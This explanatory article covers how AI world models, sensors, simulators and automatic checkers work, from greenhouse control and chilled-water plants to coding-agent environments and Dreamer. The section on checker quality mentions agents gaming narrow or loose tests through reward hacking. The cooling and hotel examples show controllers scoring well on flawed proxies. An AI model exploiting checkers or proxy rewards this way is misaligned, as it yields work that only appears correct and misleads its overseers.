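# How AI systems measure, model and simulate the world they optimise, and what their models miss

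## What does it mean for an AI system to model the state of the world?

In artificial intelligence, a world model predicts how an environment changes, including in response to actions. A chess program has a perfect one, because the rules of chess fix the position that follows every move. A program that steers a car or heats a building has an approximate one at best, because nobody can write out the rules of traffic or weather in full and the program's sensors detect only part of what is happening.

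The quality of the model matters most when a machine optimises, meaning it searches for the actions that make some number as high as possible. The machine compares actions by their predicted results, so even a large effect does not affect the comparison if the sensors do not register it and the model does not predict it. Engineers therefore add instrumentation (the sensors, logs, controls and automatic checks through which a system observes and acts) and build simulators (programs that imitate an environment so that a system can try out actions).

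### A greenhouse

Suppose a computer controls the climate in a tomato greenhouse. The greenhouse's *state* is everything about it at one moment that affects what happens next: the heat and moisture in the air, the water in the soil, the sugar stored in the plants, and whether whitefly are breeding under the leaves. The computer's *observation* consists of readings from a thermometer and a humidity sensor, which contain far less information than the state and nothing about insects. An *action* is a setting of the equipment, such as opening the roof vents. The *policy* is the rule for choosing actions based on what the system has observed. The *reward* is the number that training or planning is meant to maximise, here the income from fruit minus the bills.

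*GreenLight-Gym* (van Laatum, van Henten and Boersma, 2024) sets out a problem of this kind in full. One of its policies is a short list of rules that a grower might use, such as starting the boiler when the air falls below 19.5 °C in the light period and opening the vents when relative humidity passes 85%. The reward is the value of new fruit growth minus the cost of heat, carbon dioxide and lamps, and minus a penalty when the air leaves set limits, such as 15 to 34 °C.

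Algorithms have run real greenhouses this way too. *Autonomous Greenhouse Cultivation of Dwarf Tomato* (Maree, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how, in the autumn of 2024, six algorithms each controlled a 96-square-metre compartment that their teams could not enter. Each compartment started with about 600 potted plants. The standard equipment included soil probes in three of the pots, one box that measured the air, one light sensor and one camera that took a picture every hour. All six algorithms made a profit, but it was harder to measure the crop's condition well enough to choose the day of harvest.

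The reward in that trial was also a stand-in. Shops sell dwarf tomato plants largely as ornaments, but the organisers had no unambiguous way to score beauty, so they priced each plant mainly by its weight of ripe fruit. Such a measurable substitute is called a *proxy objective*.

### The environment as a Markov decision process

The usual mathematical description is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, build it from four parts:

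- S, the set of possible states. One member might be "18 °C, dry air, no pests".
- A, the set of actions.
- T(s′ | s, a), the transition rule: the probability that the environment is in state s′ at the next step, given that it is in state s now and the system takes action a. If the vents open on a cold morning, T might give probability 0.7 to 17 °C and 0.3 to 16 °C.
- R(s, a), the reward to expect from taking action a in state s.

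The "Markov" condition on T and R is that the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action. Whoever defines the state is mostly responsible for meeting this condition. If yesterday's temperature would improve the forecast for tonight, perhaps because the concrete floor stores heat, then the state should include the floor's temperature.

A policy, written π, assigns an action to each state. Its value in state s is the reward it can expect from there onwards:

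V(s) = R(s, π(s)) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, π(s)) V(s′), summing over the next states s′.

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that come later. It sets a soft *planning horizon*, which is how many steps ahead consequences still count. With γ = 0.99, a euro earned 100 steps from now counts as 37 cents. If each step lasts five minutes, as in GreenLight-Gym, 100 steps is little more than eight hours. T also appears inside the formula's sum, so a planner that has T wrong will misjudge the value of its options even if its reward function is perfect.

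### When the system cannot see the state

An MDP assumes that the system has access to the exact state s, which the greenhouse computer does not. Two mornings can give identical readings of temperature and humidity, one with whitefly and one without. This is called *partial observability*, meaning that the observations do not determine the state. A policy that uses only the latest reading must treat both mornings alike.

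The partially observable version of the framework, the POMDP, adds a set of possible observations and an observation rule O(o | s′, a), the probability of reading o when action a has led to state s′. In place of a known state, the system carries a probability b(s) for every state. Researchers call this list of probabilities a *belief state*, though the term is technical and a spreadsheet could hold one. After action a and observation o, the new belief is

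b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) × Σ T(s′ | s, a) b(s) ÷ Pr(o | a, b), summing over the earlier states s.

The sum applies the transition rule to the old probabilities to give a prediction. The factor O then corrects the prediction using the new reading, and the division makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the owner installs a pest alarm. It sounds on 80% of days when pests are present and on 20% of days when they are absent. The prediction step has just put the probability of pests at 0.1, and the alarm sounds. Out of 1,000 such greenhouses, 100 have pests and 80 of those sound the alarm; 900 are clean and 180 of those sound it too. So 80 alarms out of 260 are genuine:

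0.8 × 0.1 ÷ (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.08 ÷ 0.26 ≈ 0.31.

The alarm has tripled the probability of pests, but "no pests" is still more likely. A second alarm would raise the probability to 0.64, if the alarm's errors are independent from day to day and the pests have neither come nor gone in between. If the alarm had not gone off on the first day, the probability would have fallen from 0.1 to about 0.03.

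Acting as if the most likely state were certain would be a mistake. Suppose an untreated infestation costs €1,000 and a treatment that always works costs €200. If the probability of infestation is 0.31, doing nothing costs €310 on average, so treating is better, even though the greenhouse is probably clean. Paying someone €20 to inspect the greenhouse, and treating only if they find something, costs about €82 on average, which is cheaper than either. The framework treats inspection like any other action because, as Kaelbling and colleagues point out, every action can both change the world and bring information, and a single calculation accounts for both.

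In that calculation, the planner scores an action by averaging the reward over its own probabilities, Σ b(s) R(s, a), so it seems to earn reward just for assigning high probability to good states. They acknowledge this and answer that the probabilities come from correct transition and observation rules, and so match how often each state really occurs. The answer is sound, but if either rule is wrong, the expected score can rise while the greenhouse gets no better.

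### Three things that share a name

People use "world model" for at least three kinds of object.

One is the hand-built simulator. GreenLight, the model underneath GreenLight-Gym, is a set of equations for greenhouse physics and tomato growth. It takes 28 numbers describing the indoor climate and the crop, along with 8 control inputs, 10 weather inputs and 208 fixed parameters, and computes the 28 numbers for the next step. Those 28 variables and their values are a *modelled state*, as opposed to the real greenhouse's state. A simulator can produce large numbers of trial runs for training without putting a crop at risk, as *Calibration-First Reward-Component Auditing for Reinforcement Learning Control in Smart Greenhouses* (2026) notes. Maree and colleagues, who gave their teams a simulator to prepare with, hold that purely simulated experiments never capture the full intricacies of a developing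 crop.

A learned predictor does the same job without anyone writing the equations. Training adjusts a neural network's parameters until its predictions match recorded data. Feeding those predictions back in as inputs produces a *rollout*, a sequence of predicted steps. The network's modelled state is usually a list of unlabelled numbers. For this reason, Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use separate symbols in *Agentic World Modeling*, with x for the hidden state of the environment and z for the internal state the network has learned.

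A model can also be implicit in a policy's behaviour. The grower's rules in GreenLight-Gym use a forecast of the day's sunlight to decide when the lamps are on, but they don't predict how the greenhouse will respond. Still, the rule that closes the thermal screens when the outdoor air drops below 5 °C by day reflects its designer's knowledge that glass loses heat. Training can build similar facts into a network's behaviour, even if the network was never trained to predict anything. An implicit model is harder to inspect because it has no separate component for predicting, for example, what happens if the vents open.

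### Where the idea comes from

In *The Nature of Explanation*, the psychologist Kenneth Craik (1943) proposed that an organism may carry a "small-scale model" of external reality and of its own possible actions, and try out alternatives on it before acting. By a model, Craik meant a physical system that works in the same way as the process it imitates, in the respects that matter at the time. It need not look like that process, as Kelvin's tide predictor, an assembly of pulleys, shows. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, tried to show that regulation requires a model. They proved only that, among the regulators that make outcomes as predictable as possible, the simplest always responds to the same event in the system in the same way. They call this mapping from events to responses a model, a weak sense of the word in which even a vent that opens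 by a fixed amount for each level of humidity has one. They also grant that equally successful regulators can fail to be models if they are needlessly complicated. Around 1990, the computer scientist Richard Sutton turned the idea of trying out actions on a model into a learning program called Dyna, which combined real experience, learning a model, planning and acting in a single loop. The phrase "world model" became popular in 2018 through work by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber on networks that learn a compressed picture of a game and how it changes.

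### What the surveys disagree about

The term "world model" no longer has an agreed meaning. *Understanding World or Predicting Future?* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a debate over whether a world model should represent how the world works or forecast what comes next. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), from a team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, favours understanding. It defines a world model as a compressed model of the physical world's state transitions, built with finite computing resources, and treats prediction as a means to understanding. It also discusses Fei-Fei Li's division of world models into renderers, which produce images; simulators, which predict changes of state; and planners, which propose actions.

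A smaller dispute is whether the world model includes the reward. When Ding and colleagues describe reinforcement learning, the training of a policy by trial and reward, they count the reward function as part of the world model, along with the transition rule. Chu and colleagues exclude both the reward and the policy. Their convention is more useful for tracing failures, because it distinguishes a system that predicts wrongly from one that predicts correctly but pursues the wrong goal.

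*How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) draws a distinction that matters for any system that chooses actions. In the broad sense, a world model is anything that generates future states, including a program that makes realistic video, while in the narrow sense it must predict what would happen if the system took a given action. A model can meet the broad definition and fail the narrow one even when its data are accurate. For example, growers open the vents when the air is damp, so in their records open vents go together with high humidity. A model that only produces plausible continuations of those records may predict damp air whenever the vents are open. But opening the vents dries the air, and a controller has to predict that effect. The model of the records estimates Pr(future | history), while the controller requires Pr(future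 | history, do(action)), where "do" means that something outside the usual pattern sets the action. *World Models* (2026), a survey of 322 sources, applies a similar test of function and concludes that realism has advanced faster than reliability in predicting the effects of interventions.

### Four ways a modelled state can be wrong

Craik expected every working model to break down somewhere, either because it has properties that the real process lacks or because it lacks properties that the process has. In a system that observes, predicts and acts, these breakdowns fall into four kinds.

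The model may have *wrong dynamics*, meaning that it includes the right variables but has the wrong rules for how they change, so its T differs from the world's. Van Laatum and colleagues give the example of extreme humidity, which harms crop yield and quality. A simulator that tracks humidity but omits this harm can give a high reward for conditions that would damage real tomatoes.

Or the model may have a *missing variable*. If its states describe only air and plants, no evidence can raise the probability that pests are present, because none of its states includes pests. Connecting the pest alarm to the computer would not fix this by itself. Pest damage would show up as plants doing worse than predicted, which looks much like bad luck or wrong dynamics.

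A model can also include a variable but have a *stale or mistaken value* for it. In the 2024 trial, an algorithm could order wider spacing between plants, but staff carried out such orders by hand, once a day. A program that recorded the new spacing as soon as it gave the order would have had the wrong value for some hours, even if its equations and sensors were faultless.

The remaining kind is a *corrupted measurement*, in which the process that produces the readings no longer matches the observation rule O. Ordinary noise, such as the pest alarm's false alarms, doesn't harm the calculation, because O already includes it at its true rate. But if the alarm's battery dies, the computer still treats silence as evidence that there are no pests. The probability of pests falls from 0.1 to 0.027 after one day and to 0.007 after two, if nothing else changes, while the whitefly breed. A new reading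 would correct a stale value, but each new reading from the dead alarm increases the error. Dirt, a broken wire or a person can also corrupt a measurement, as can the controller itself if its heater warms the thermometer more than the room.

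## What must be measured before a system can optimise an environment?

A greenhouse computer with a broken pest alarm still has most of what it needs to optimise the greenhouse: thermometers, motorised vents, a price for tomatoes and a record of every past day. Most places have far less. A program can't optimise anything in a forest or an office until somebody installs sensors and motors there.

An environment has to supply five things:

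- Measurements of the variables that matter. Without them, the system faces partial observability, like the greenhouse computer that had no way to detect whitefly.
- Controls that affect those variables. A program that can only watch may forecast the harvest very well, but it can't improve it.
- A score. Without one, the system has no way to rank two outcomes, however accurately it predicts both.
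- Logs of what the system observed, what it did and what followed. Without logs, a learner can't connect an action with a result that arrives hours later.
- For learning by trial and error, a way to start again. Otherwise the second attempt begins in whatever mess the first one left, and the learner can't tell a better action from a luckier start.

*Code as Agent Harness* (2026) gives a similar list for AI agents that work in software: a runnable state, rules for how it changes, channels for feedback and a way to verify success.

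### Observability and controllability

Control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how to steer machines, has exact versions of the first two requirements. A system is *observable* if its readings over time, together with the known control inputs, determine its state. It is *controllable* if some sequence of inputs can take it from any state to any other. The engineer Rudolf Kálmán introduced observability for linear systems, in which each variable's next value is a weighted sum of the present values and inputs.

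A trolley on a straight, frictionless track is about the smallest interesting case. Its state has two variables, position p in metres and velocity v in metres per second. A motor changes the velocity by u each second:

p′ = p + v

v′ = v + u

Suppose the trolley's motor is off and a sensor measures its position. If the sensor reads 3 m and then 5 m a second later, the velocity must be 2 m/s, so two position readings are enough to calculate velocity. If a speedometer replaces the position sensor and keeps reading 2 m/s, the trolley could be anywhere on the track, however long the readings continue. Someone who knew the starting point could work out the position by adding up the speeds, but the speedometer can't supply the starting point.

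The rank test checks this by expressing each reading in terms of the starting p and v. The position sensor's first reading is 1·p + 0·v and its second is 1·p + 1·v, which gives the rows (1, 0) and (1, 1). Neither row is a multiple of the other, so they give two independent equations for two unknowns. The number of independent rows is the *rank*, and the system is observable if the rank equals the number of state variables. The speedometer gives the row (0, 1) twice, so its rank is 1 and the system is not observable from the speedometer alone.

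In general, the next state is x′ = Ax + Bu and the reading is y = Cx. For n variables, the test for observability stacks the rows C, CA, …, CAⁿ⁻¹. Readings after the n-th never raise the rank of this matrix. The test for controllability does the same with the columns B, AB, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B, which hold the effects of a push in the last step, the step before it, and so on. The crane in the table lifts the trolley and sets it down further along, still rolling at the same speed.

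| Equipment | First vector | Second vector | Rank | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position sensor | C = (1, 0) | CA = (1, 1) | 2 | Observable |
| Speedometer | C = (0, 1) | CA = (0, 1) | 1 | Not observable |
| Motor | B = (0, 1) | AB = (1, 1) | 2 | Controllable |
| Crane | B = (1, 0) | AB = (1, 0) | 1 | Not controllable |

The motor moves the trolley from rest at 0 m to rest at 3 m by adding 3 m/s in the first second and removing it in the next. The crane could reach any position but could never stop a rolling trolley.

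The test gives a yes-or-no result and doesn't account for sensor noise. If each position reading may be wrong by 10 cm, the velocity calculated from two readings a second apart may be wrong by 20 cm/s. The test also assumes that the model is correct. If A has no entry for whitefly, a greenhouse can pass with full rank while the whitefly multiply. And a system often doesn't need complete control. A cooling plant can't control the weather, but it can measure the weather and respond.

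### Chilling water for two buildings

Meeting these requirements takes a lot of work in practice, as a project on cooling plants shows. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes this joint project of DeepMind, Google and Trane, a firm that supplies building controls. A learning program ran the plants that chill water for air conditioning at two sites, a university and a commercial building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

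The team selected 50 of the 176 available measurements for the program, which set 12 controls every five minutes, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps running. Its reward was the negative of the energy used. It also had to respect 59 limits on its actions and 24 on the resulting readings. Writing these limits down was slow because the managers could recognise an unacceptable situation on sight but had never had to list every such situation in advance. When a combination of limits ruled out every possible action, the program returned control to the plant's ordinary rule-based controller.

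At each step, ten neural networks predicted the energy use and the 24 readings subject to limits for up to 100,000 candidate actions. The program discarded any candidate predicted to break a limit. It usually chose the remaining candidate with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a penalty where the networks' predictions differed. 5% of the time, it tried a promising action with a less certain outcome. The networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead, but a chiller could switch on or off at most once every two hours, so the team used hand-written rules to set the number of chillers.

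The team could not reset the plant and repeat the same summer with each controller, so they alternated daily between the learning program and Trane's controller. The analysts dropped the two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. Over three months at each site, the learning program used about 9% less energy at one and 13% less at the other than Trane's controller, which engineers had recently tuned.

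The logs had a less obvious problem. Trane's controller followed fixed rules, so many of its actions never varied in the historical data. Networks trained on that data predicted well but ignored the actions, just as a model trained on a grower's records can miss the effect of opening the vents. Low prediction error did not reveal this, so the team had to write tests that changed one action, held everything else fixed and compared the predicted effect with what engineers expected. For some relationships this was not enough, and the team trained only on data from days when the program was in control, although the old controller had produced about ten times as much.

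Sensors drifted too. In some periods the thermometer inside a chiller read 2°F higher than the one in the shared supply pipe. The program learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which brought the pipe's reading to the 45°F limit. Luo and colleagues present this as a correction for a miscalibrated sensor. That is right if the pipe's thermometer was accurate, but the two readings alone can't establish that. If the chiller's thermometer was the accurate one, the water was 2°F too warm and the program earned a better score for it.

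### Cooling systems since then

The best-known claim in this field dates from 2016, when Google reported that machine learning had cut the energy used to cool its data centres by up to 40%. At first people carried out the system's recommendations; DeepMind's *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* describes the later change to direct control. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that critics faulted the 40% figure for lacking peer review and reproducibility. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts the two Trane sites as real reinforcement learning, though as field experiments rather than a lasting rollout. It does not count Google's data centres, because no public primary source shows that the controller was more than a predictive one.

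*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that controlled the air-cooling units of a working data centre for 2,000 hours in total and saved 14 to 21% of the cooling system's energy without breaking a safety limit. Its state has about 80 variables, and it controls a fan speed and a valve for each cooling unit, which makes 22 controls in a room with 11 units. The policy learned from historical logs, without a simulator. Conventional controllers had produced the logs, so they covered few situations, and the team partly compensated by building physical constraints and the layout of the room into the model. Part of the policy's score is the cube of each fan's speed, because a fan's power use rises with the cube of its speed, so slowing a fan by 10% cuts its power use by about 27%.

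Meta instead trained its controller in a physics-based simulator. Meta's *Closed loop cooling explained* (2026) reports that it has extended the method to its air-cooled data centres. In a pilot at one site, the method cut the supply fans' energy use by 20% and water use by 4%. The 20% is not comparable with the savings of Zhan and colleagues, because fans are only part of a cooling system. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns more generally that operators may learn little from published savings about what they would save themselves.

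*From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller for a hotel's chilled-water valves. It has run only in shadow mode, where it logs recommendations for 104 units but nobody carries them out. The team trained the first version in a simulator built from the building's logs. For some rooms, the simulator reproduced the old controller's pattern of opening valves when rooms were hot, instead of the effect of opening a valve. The team also found that a bonus for low energy use would reward the controller for keeping a valve shut even when guests were too hot, so they set the bonus to zero.

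Their plan for measuring savings is worth copying. A separate model, fitted only to days when the old controller ran the building, estimates how much energy that controller would have used in the same weather. The model takes no data from the learning components, following the design rule to verify "with an instrument the system cannot touch".

Ullah, Begum and Ullah (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers*, classified 28 studies of data-centre control from their abstracts. Eighteen tested their methods only in simulation, and five tested them on physical hardware or at a production site. None of the 28 counted the water the data centre drew.

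### Software as an environment

Software is much easier to equip. A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions such as running a command or editing a file. Engineers place the agent in a *container*, a sealed package of files and programs that behaves like a separate computer and starts with the same contents every time. The state is the contents of the files, databases and running services. The agent observes the text that its commands print. The training system resets the environment by deleting the container and starting another. *LEGO-RL* (2026) describes a training system for coding agents that uses a fresh container for every attempt.

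An automatic checker produces the score, and for bug-fixing tasks most of the checker comes from the project's history. The builder finds a change that fixed a reported bug and restores the code to its state just before that change. The bug report becomes the task, and the developers' own tests become the checker. At least one test must fail before the fix and pass after it, which shows that the tests detect the bug. Other tests should pass both before and after the fix, so that an agent gets no credit for repairing one feature and breaking another.

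AI agents now do much of this construction. For *Longtail-SWE* (2026), a collection of tasks in less common programming languages, an agent works out how to install, build and test each project, and the pipeline then repeats those steps in a clean container. *GLM-5* (2026), a report on the Chinese language model of the same name, describes more than 10,000 such environments in nine programming languages.

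Researchers have to invent more when a task has no ready-made history. *Terminal-World* (2026) has one agent write setup scripts and another check that the required programs and services are in place, because a script can finish without an error and still leave a service broken. Tests then examine the state that the working agent leaves behind. *LiteCoder-Terminal* (2026) adjusts the task itself by requiring a fixed location for every input and output file and an exact output format, down to the column names and the number of decimal places. This kind of checker needs a single format, even though a person could summarise sales figures, for example, in many acceptable forms.

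### How good are the checkers?

A task that runs without errors can still be flawed. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the example of instructions too vague for an agent to know what the checker requires. To catch such flaws, it asks a language model about each quality criterion three times and rejects the task if any answer is negative. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) measured a related fault in artificial websites built for training. On the unrepaired sites, 12.4% of tasks were marked feasible by the internal checker but found impossible by both a separate analyser and human auditors. Automated repair reduced this to 2.3%.

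The clearest evidence comes from tests of coding ability, which use the same machinery as training. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 bug-fixing problems already screened by human reviewers. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports an audit of 138 of them, each reviewed by at least six experienced engineers, that found material flaws in 59.4%. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required specific implementation details and so rejected programs that worked. The auditors had picked problems that one model did not reliably solve, so the rate for all 500 is probably lower, but it would be about 16% even if the other 362 had no flaws. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken in SWE-Bench Pro, a different and widely used set.

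These errors do more harm in training than in testing, because a flawed training task rewards the wrong behaviour every time the agent meets it, while a flawed test question gives a wrong mark only once. An agent trained with tests that are too narrow learns to guess the details the checker requires, and tests that are too loose reward work that doesn't function, which invites reward hacking. People in the industry told Epoch AI, a research group, that resistance to reward hacking is a main criterion of quality and takes many rounds of revision to achieve.

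### Why code and mathematics came first

Even with these flaws, code is unusually convenient to optimise. The chiller plant yielded about 300 data points a day, whereas a thousand containers running ten-minute attempts yield 144,000 complete attempts a day, all from known starting states and with no risk to a building. Mathematics is similarly convenient, because a program can compare a final answer with the known one or check every step of a formal proof, and a failed attempt does no damage.

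When an agent writes a company's marketing plan, the result arrives months later, competitors and the economy affect it, and nobody can rerun the same year with a different plan. Even a perfect record of sales would not show what the plan contributed. *Reinforcement Learning without Verifiable Rewards* (Brown, 2026), a talk by an engineer at the AI company Prime Intellect, reviews the available substitutes for direct measurement, including language models as judges, scoring guides and simulated tools. These substitutes make it possible to train systems on more kinds of work, but each has its own measurement errors. For example, if a judge scores long reports more highly, the system being trained will learn to write long reports.

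Office work falls between code and marketing in how easily it can be checked. Epoch AI found that environments for business tasks, such as navigating the sales software Salesforce, filing reports and editing spreadsheets, were a major area of growth. Much of this work leaves a record that a checker can read, but it is harder to check whether a report was worth filing.

### Scott's forest

The rigid file formats of the terminal tasks are a small example of what the political scientist James C. Scott called *legibility*. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), Scott described how governments make people and land easy to record from a central office, using tools such as permanent surnames, standard weights, land registers and straight streets. The records leave out most of what local people know. Scott's larger claim is that governments with enough power then change the place until it resembles the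 record.

The book's first example is forestry in Prussia and Saxony from the late eighteenth century. Officials wanted to know how much timber, and so how much revenue, a forest would yield. Foresters hammered a coloured nail into each tree in sample plots, using one colour for each size class, then counted the nails left over to work out how many trees were in each class. They converted these counts into volumes of wood using tables based on a standard tree. The tables suited a forest of identical trees, and foresters began to plant such forests, mostly Norway spruce of a single age in straight rows, with the undergrowth cleared.

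This worked very well for one generation of trees. The second grew less well, and Scott cites an estimate that production fell by 20 to 30%. The first generation had grown in soil that the old mixed forest had built up. Clearing the dead wood and undergrowth removed much of what renewed that soil, and the uniform stands had little protection against storms and pests. The timber tables left out all of this, as well as the grazing, firewood and medicinal plants that villagers lost. Since spruce takes many decades to mature, about a century passed before the damage was plain.

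People also rearrange places to suit machines. The philosopher Luciano Floridi calls this "enveloping". A dishwasher, for example, works because engineers built a box in which its simple movements are enough. In many Amazon warehouses, robots navigate by codes stuck to the floor, in areas that people normally stay out of. At the Trane sites, engineers overhauled the plants to make them "AI ready" before the trial began. These changes are often sensible, and some, like the dishwasher's box, harm nobody.

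That is one reason to doubt how far Scott's account applies to AI. Another is that Prussian officials simplified because clerks and paper could handle only so much. A neural network can take in photographs, free text and readings from eighty sensors at once, so it may not need the world simplified as much as a timber table did. This applies to observations but not to the score, because training still ranks a controller's actions by a single number, however many readings the controller takes.

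Training environments also differ from forests because they are copies, so simplifying a repository inside a container doesn't change the original. The comparison is closer when a company reorganises its real work so that agents can do it and checkers can grade it. The company might still avoid a slow decline like that of the Prussian forests, because it can retrain a system overnight while a forester must wait decades for a tree to grow, but retraining can correct only the damage it has measured.

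Scott's argument is narrower than many uses of it. In the book, legibility led to disaster only when combined with planners who had great confidence in their designs, a state willing to impose those designs and people too weak to resist. Scott also accepted that public health and welfare depend on the same kinds of records. At the Trane sites, operators could switch back to the old controller whenever they wanted, and the building switched back automatically if the program broke a limit by too much. The comparison with forestry fits better where the people affected cannot override the system.

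## How do AI systems learn a model of the world and plan with it?

A network trained on a log of observations, actions and rewards can stand in for the real greenhouse while a program tries out actions. Ha and Schmidhuber trained a policy inside a learned model in 2018, and the best-known system of this kind since then is Dreamer. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes its third version, which used the same settings to learn more than 150 tasks, from playing Atari games to controlling simulated robots.

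### One cycle of Dreamer

Suppose Dreamer controls the tomato greenhouse and observes it through a camera. Predicting whole pictures would be slow, so Dreamer plans with a *latent state*, a much shorter list of numbers that a network computes from the pictures. One cycle of training has five steps.

1. **Encode.** A network called the encoder turns the current picture xₜ into a code zₜ. It also uses hₜ, a running summary of earlier codes and actions, because one picture can't show, for example, how long the heater has been on. Together, hₜ and zₜ are the modelled state.
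2. **Predict.** Another network computes the summary from the previous step: hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁), where a is the action. From hₜ alone, before the new picture arrives, a predictor gives probabilities for the code zₜ. Two further networks predict the reward and whether the episode continues.
3. **Roll forward.** Starting from a real moment in the log, the policy chooses an action, the model predicts the next code and reward, and the predicted code becomes the input for the next step. Each of these rollouts lasts 16 steps.
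4. **Train the policy** on the rollouts, so that it chooses actions with high predicted reward more often.
5. **Collect new data.** The policy acts in the real environment, and the results go into the log from which the model learns.

The last step provides real data that can correct the model. If the model wrongly predicts that tomatoes thrive with the vents shut, the policy will learn to shut them, and the next log entries will record damp air and poor growth.

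### What the training minimises

Training adjusts the world model to make a single number, the loss, as small as possible. In Dreamer it has three parts:

L = L_pred + L_dyn + 0.1 × L_rep

The first part penalises the model for giving low probability to what happened:

L_pred = −ln p(xₜ | hₜ, zₜ) − ln p(rₜ | hₜ, zₜ) − ln p(cₜ | hₜ, zₜ)

Here r is the reward and c records whether the episode continued. The term for x requires a network called the decoder to rebuild the picture from the latent state, so the latent state must contain enough information to rebuild it.

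The other two parts compare the encoder's probabilities for the code, q, which take the new picture into account, with the predictor's probabilities, p, which don't:

L_dyn = L_rep = max(1, KL[q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ) ‖ p(zₜ | hₜ)])

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they differ. If the encoder's network, given the picture, assigns a probability close to 1 to a value that the predictor gave 0.01, the divergence is about ln 100, or 4.6. L_dyn and L_rep have the same value, but L_dyn changes the predictor to improve its predictions, while L_rep changes the encoder to make its codes easier to predict.

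A model trained only to make codes easy to predict could give every picture the same code. L_pred prevents this, because the decoder can't reconstruct different pictures from the same code. The floor of 1 also helps by switching off both comparisons once the predictions are close. According to Hafner and colleagues, earlier world models needed a different weight on L_rep for each kind of environment. Three-dimensional scenes contain a lot of detail that doesn't matter for control, so they need strong simplification, but in some games a few pixels decide the outcome. The small weight of 0.1, combined with the floor, worked for both.

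### From predictions to a policy

At five minutes a step, a 16-step rollout covers only 80 minutes, which is too short for a tomato to ripen. Dreamer therefore trains a *critic*, a network that estimates the value of a state, and uses its estimate to account for rewards after the rollout's last step. The discount factor is 0.997, so a reward 1,000 steps away still counts for about 5% of its size.

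For each step of a rollout, the program combines the predicted rewards and the critic's estimates into a return Rₜ. The critic's loss is −Σ ln p(Rₜ | sₜ), which trains it to predict these returns. The policy's loss is −Σ (Rₜ − vₜ) ln π(aₜ | sₜ), where vₜ is the critic's prediction. The program rescales the difference Rₜ − vₜ before using it in this loss. If the critic predicted 10 and the return was 12, training makes that action more likely. A return of 8 would make it less likely. A small bonus for varied actions keeps the policy exploring. Both the return and the critic's prediction come from learned networks, so an error in the model can make a bad action look good.

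*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, calls this method *background planning* because all the work with the model happens before the policy has to act. Dreamer's predecessor, PlaNet, instead planned each time it had to act. It compared many sequences of actions in its model, carried out the first action of the best one, then started again from the new observation. Engineers call this procedure *model predictive control*. It needs far more computation per action, but it can use a corrected model or a new goal immediately, whereas Dreamer has to retrain its policy first.

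### Diamonds from recorded games

The video game Minecraft has long been a test of planning, because a player who wants a diamond must first make a wooden pickaxe, then a stone one, then an iron one. The third version of the Dreamer algorithm learned to collect diamonds from scratch by playing for 100 million steps, or about 58 days of game time. A robot that learned by the same method would break many objects in the process.

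*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, a system that learned without playing the game at all. It trained only on 2,541 hours of recorded human play, including the players' mouse and keyboard actions. A network with 2 billion parameters first learned to predict the video, then the players' actions and the rewards. Finally, the policy improved through trial and error in rollouts that the network generated.

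Dreamer 4 predicts the next frame by *diffusion*. The network receives a noisy version of the frame's code and learns to recover the clean one. The basic loss is the squared difference ‖ẑ − z‖² between the recovered code ẑ and the true code z. Dreamer 4 also trains the network to match two small denoising steps with one larger step, so it needs only four steps per frame, while typical diffusion models need 64 or more. This makes it fast enough to run at 21 frames a second on one graphics processor.

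Two design choices prevent predictions that are too favourable. The part of the network that predicts the video has no access to the task, because a model given the instruction "mine a diamond" might learn to predict diamonds whatever the player did. The policy learned from clips in which players succeeded, but the video prediction was trained on an unselected sample, because a model trained mostly on successes would predict success too often.

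The team tested the finished policy in 1,000 new Minecraft worlds, with an hour of play in each. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of them and an iron pickaxe in 29%. It found diamonds in only seven worlds (0.7%), but no earlier system had found any without practising in the game. VPT, an OpenAI system that imitated about 100 times as much recorded play, seldom got further than making sticks. An imitator built on Gemma 3, a general model of images and text, made the iron pickaxe in 11% of worlds. The advantage of training on rollouts over plain imitation was largest for the hardest items. A fixed list of subtasks guided Dreamer 4 through each game, so it did not work out the order of the items itself.

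The researchers also tested the world model separately by asking a person to play inside it. The player could complete 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat. In the large version of Oasis, an earlier model of the game, the player completed 5. After the player placed a few blocks, Oasis tended to add large structures that nobody had built. In recordings of Minecraft, a row of blocks often comes before a building, just as open vents go with damp air in a grower's records. Dreamer 4 is limited too, because its predictions use only the last 9.6 seconds of video, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change for no reason.

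Perhaps the most useful result for robotics is that the model needed a record of the actions for only a small share of its video, since video is plentiful but video with recorded actions is scarce. When the team supplied the actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours, the model still achieved 85% of the benefit of having them all on one measure of picture accuracy, and 100% on another. It could also apply the actions in two regions of the game for which it had seen video but no actions, with 76% and 80% of the benefit.

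### What should a model predict?

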